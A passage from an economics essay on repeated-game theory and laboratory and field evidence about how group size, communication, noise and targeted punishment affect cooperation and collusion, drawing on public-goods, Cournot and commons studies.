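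Experimental subjects are much worse at reaching the more intricate outcomes that the folk theorem allows. Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel changed the payoffs midway through a session so that players could no longer sustain constant cooperation but could still take turns exploiting each other. Cooperation dropped quickly, and there were only some signs of turn-taking.

Play in two-player dilemmas is therefore far more predictable than the folk theorems suggest. The payoffs and δ predict fairly well whether experienced strangers will mostly defect or mostly cooperate, though less well when p* is between about 0.2 and 0.5. But these experiments can't settle the pessimist's worry about the thermostat game, because no equilibrium of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is worse for anyone than mutual defection.

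### Being sure of everyone

In a larger group, a player may have to be confident about many people at once. Suppose all N players must cooperate for cooperation to continue, and each of the others independently plays grim with probability p. The chance that all of them do is p^(N−1). The threshold that a pair applies to one partner now applies to this product, so the belief needed about each of the others is

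(p*)^(1/(N−1)).

If a player in a pair needs a belief of 0.5 that the other will cooperate, a player in a group of four needs a belief of 0.79 for each of the other three, and a player in a group of ten needs 0.93 for each of the other nine.

The same reasoning applies to the contribution game with an accurate list of names, if every member either never contributes or contributes until someone fails to. Contributing in the first round lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 − 1/N. If everyone else contributes, it secures 0.5 in every later round, which is worth 0.5 × δ/(1−δ). Contributing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that all the others contribute is at least (1 − 2/N)(1−δ)/δ. For a large group at δ = 0.9, that chance is only about one in nine, but because all the others must contribute, a player still needs a great deal of confidence in each of them.

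| Players | Belief needed in each other player, if a pair needs 0.5 | Belief needed in the contribution game at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 0.998 |

Universal contribution is an equilibrium in all these groups, because δ = 0.9 is well above the 0.5 it requires. But in a group of a hundred, a member who thinks each of the others has a 3 per cent chance of holding back does better by holding back too. Larger groups can therefore fall back to the one-shot equilibrium because members doubt one another, even without noise or players committed to defecting.

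### Two, four and ten players

Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, designed an experiment around this formula. A participant got $20 in a round if everyone in the group cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. Cooperating cost $9 in some sessions and $1 in others, whatever the rest of the group did. After each round, participants learned only whether all the others had cooperated, and the game continued with probability 3/4. Each participant played 20 repeated games with changing groups. The table shows cooperation in the last five games.

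| Players | Cost of cooperating | Belief needed in each other player | Cooperation in first rounds | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 35.7% | 18.5% |

They also chose the costs and group sizes to test whether people think of the others as a block who all cooperate or all defect. If people did, group size would make no difference, but it made a large one. At a cost of $9, going from two players to four nearly eliminated cooperation. Only one group of four ever cooperated fully at that cost, and it did so in only one round.

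The formula with independent beliefs fits later rounds well in the first two rows, where a lower cost almost exactly offsets two extra players, but less well in the other two. Cooperation in first rounds depends more on the cost than the formula predicts, apparently because people will try cooperating when it costs only a dollar. Later rounds matter more to a regulator worried about lasting collusion.

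Participants adjusted their behaviour when group size changed. When those who had played ten games in groups of four switched to pairs, first-round cooperation rose at once from 18 to 60 per cent. When others moved from pairs to groups of four, it fell gradually to 17 per cent. Ismael Martinez-Martinez and Hans-Theo Normann also found that cooperation decreases as groups grow, in a 2024 experiment where players could act in continuous time.

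Boczoń and colleagues let groups of four chat freely before each game, at the $9 cost at which groups had failed to cooperate without chat. Nearly everyone then cooperated in first rounds, and about 80 per cent did so in later ones. When δ was only 1/2, where cooperation is barely an equilibrium, chat raised first-round cooperation to 30 per cent, but it fell to about 4 per cent in later rounds. So p* is a guide for groups that cannot discuss their plans, but the equilibrium condition still limits cooperation even when groups can talk.

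In another version, groups of four succeeded if at least two members cooperated, so they had to settle who would cooperate and who would free-ride. These groups succeeded in 25.5 per cent of rounds, against 36 per cent for pairs in which both had to cooperate. The measure of strategic risk had predicted that difference. It had not predicted that these groups would do better than groups of four in which everyone had to cooperate, which never succeeded in the games compared.

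These failures lend little support to the anti-folk theorems, although the outcome looks the same. At δ = 0.9, the limits in the earlier sections rule out cooperation only in groups of roughly a hundred or more, and they apply only when signals are noisy. Here cooperation failed in groups of four with an exact signal.

### Firms, strangers and noisy signals

Market experiments show a similar pattern. In "Two are few and four are many" (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler had participants act as firms choosing how much to produce. Pairs restricted output more than groups of four did and were more likely to collude. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, later experiments have replicated this difference, including one in which output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four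 to two.

With a fixed market, adding firms also changes what each firm can earn by colluding, as in the monopoly-price example in the section on the folk theorems. Weaker incentives, as well as the difficulty of coordinating more people, can therefore reduce collusion. Boczoń and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the payoffs from cooperating and defecting the same for every group size.

Strangers find it harder to cooperate than fixed partners do. John Duffy and Jack Ochs compared fixed pairs with pairs redrawn every round, in games with a high probability of continuing. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that practice raised cooperation in the fixed pairs but not among the strangers, although contagion strategies can in theory support cooperation among strangers. Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni found in 2013 that larger groups of strangers cooperate less, and Sugaya and Wolitzky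 point out that this experiment included a version with public monitoring. When participants also had worthless tokens to exchange for help, cooperation held up as the groups grew. The tokens served as a record of past help, and nobody needed to know who had given it.

Noise harms cooperation less in pairs. In an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette, cooperation increased with the quality of the public signal. Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Fréchette later compared exact, public and private signals in the same prisoner's dilemma and found that participants kept up cooperation under all three. When signals were noisy, participants switched to more lenient strategies, which don't punish at the first bad signal. This agrees with the theory for a fixed number of players, in which noise reduces the gains from cooperation but need not end it.

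### Large groups that give anyway

In some experiments, contributions do not fall as groups get larger. In 1994 Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams reported on groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people who divided money between a private account and a public one. The large groups contributed at least as large a share as the small ones, although each person would have earned most by contributing nothing.

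These experiments hold the private return on a contribution constant across group sizes. If each member gets back 30 cents from every dollar that anyone contributes, a dollar produces $1.20 for a group of four and $30 for a group of a hundred, so someone who cares about the others has far more reason to give in the larger group. In the contribution game, by contrast, a contribution is worth a total of 1 to the group, whatever its size.

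Threats are also unlikely to explain the giving, because the participants knew how many rounds there would be. Volodymyr Lugovskyy and colleagues compared public-goods games with a known last round to games with a random ending, and found that contributions were no higher when the ending was random.

The anti-folk theorems assume that payoffs include everything players care about. If a contributor in the contribution game got an extra 0.6 of satisfaction from doing their share, contributing would be dominant and everyone would contribute in the one-shot equilibrium. The theorems would still hold, but anyone who calculated the equilibrium from the money alone would get it wrong. Experiments of this kind show why payoffs need to be measured carefully, but they provide little evidence about repeated play.

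### Punishing one or punishing all

The theorem on collective sanctions implies that large, noisy groups that depend on threats have to punish individuals. In April 2026 Sugaya and Wolitzky described this as a novel prediction and called for experiments to test it.

Firms that compete in quantities can normally punish a rival only by producing more, which lowers the price for everybody. *Collusion among many firms* (Roux and Thöni, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants in some markets could also punish a particular firm. This option increased collusion in markets of two, four, six and eight firms, and from four firms up, the effect was stronger in larger markets.

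The result is in the direction the theorem predicts, but eight firms are too few to test the theorem. By the calculations in the section on group size, collective threats work about as well as individual fines for ten players, but for twenty players they need a project that lasts 37 rounds, compared with 12 for individual fines. An experiment with groups of twenty and games of about 20 rounds would therefore tell the two apart, and a laboratory could run it.

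### Syrup, pastures and cartels

Large groups outside the laboratory often punish individuals. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers has more than 7,000 members, who produce over 90 per cent of Canada's maple syrup. It monitors each producer's sales. As Sugaya and Wolitzky recount, those who break its rules may face searches of their sugar shacks, impounded syrup, fines and lawsuits, and may eventually lose their farms. Fear that one cheat will start a price war does not seem to be why members comply.

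The case is weaker evidence about repeated games than it looks, because the government backs the federation. A fine that a producer cannot refuse changes the payoffs of a single round, like the compulsory fine of 0.6 in the section on players who never cooperate. Keeping to the rules may therefore be the equilibrium of the one-shot game the law created.

Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems come closer to the theory, since the users often enforce the rules themselves. The communities that succeeded commonly monitored accurately and aimed penalties at the offender. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, the official who fined villagers for sending too many cows to the alpine meadow could keep half of each fine. This also gave the official a reason to monitor, which takes effort that models in this field usually leave out.

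In a 1974 study of American price-fixing prosecutions, George Hay and Daniel Kelley found that most cartels had ten members or fewer. Trade associations, which can collect sales figures and organise meetings, usually took part in the larger ones. Both findings fit the chat experiment and the theorem that information has to grow with the group.

But the groups that researchers can study are not a representative sample. Prosecutors mostly catch firms that met and talked, and Boczoń and colleagues note that detected collusion often comes from such explicit agreements. Firms that collude silently leave no evidence of meetings, so the records would miss them even if they were common. Cartel size also distorts the sample. A large cartel has more people who might inform on it, which makes it easier to catch, but it may also collapse before anyone notices it.

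Studies of lasting commons also tend to miss the groups that failed. A village that tried to protect its pasture by threatening to abandon all the rules after one offence may have lost the pasture within a few years, so it would seldom appear in these studies. The surviving cases show that individual penalties can work in large groups. To learn how often collective threats fail in large groups, researchers would need to follow groups from the start, including those that broke up.
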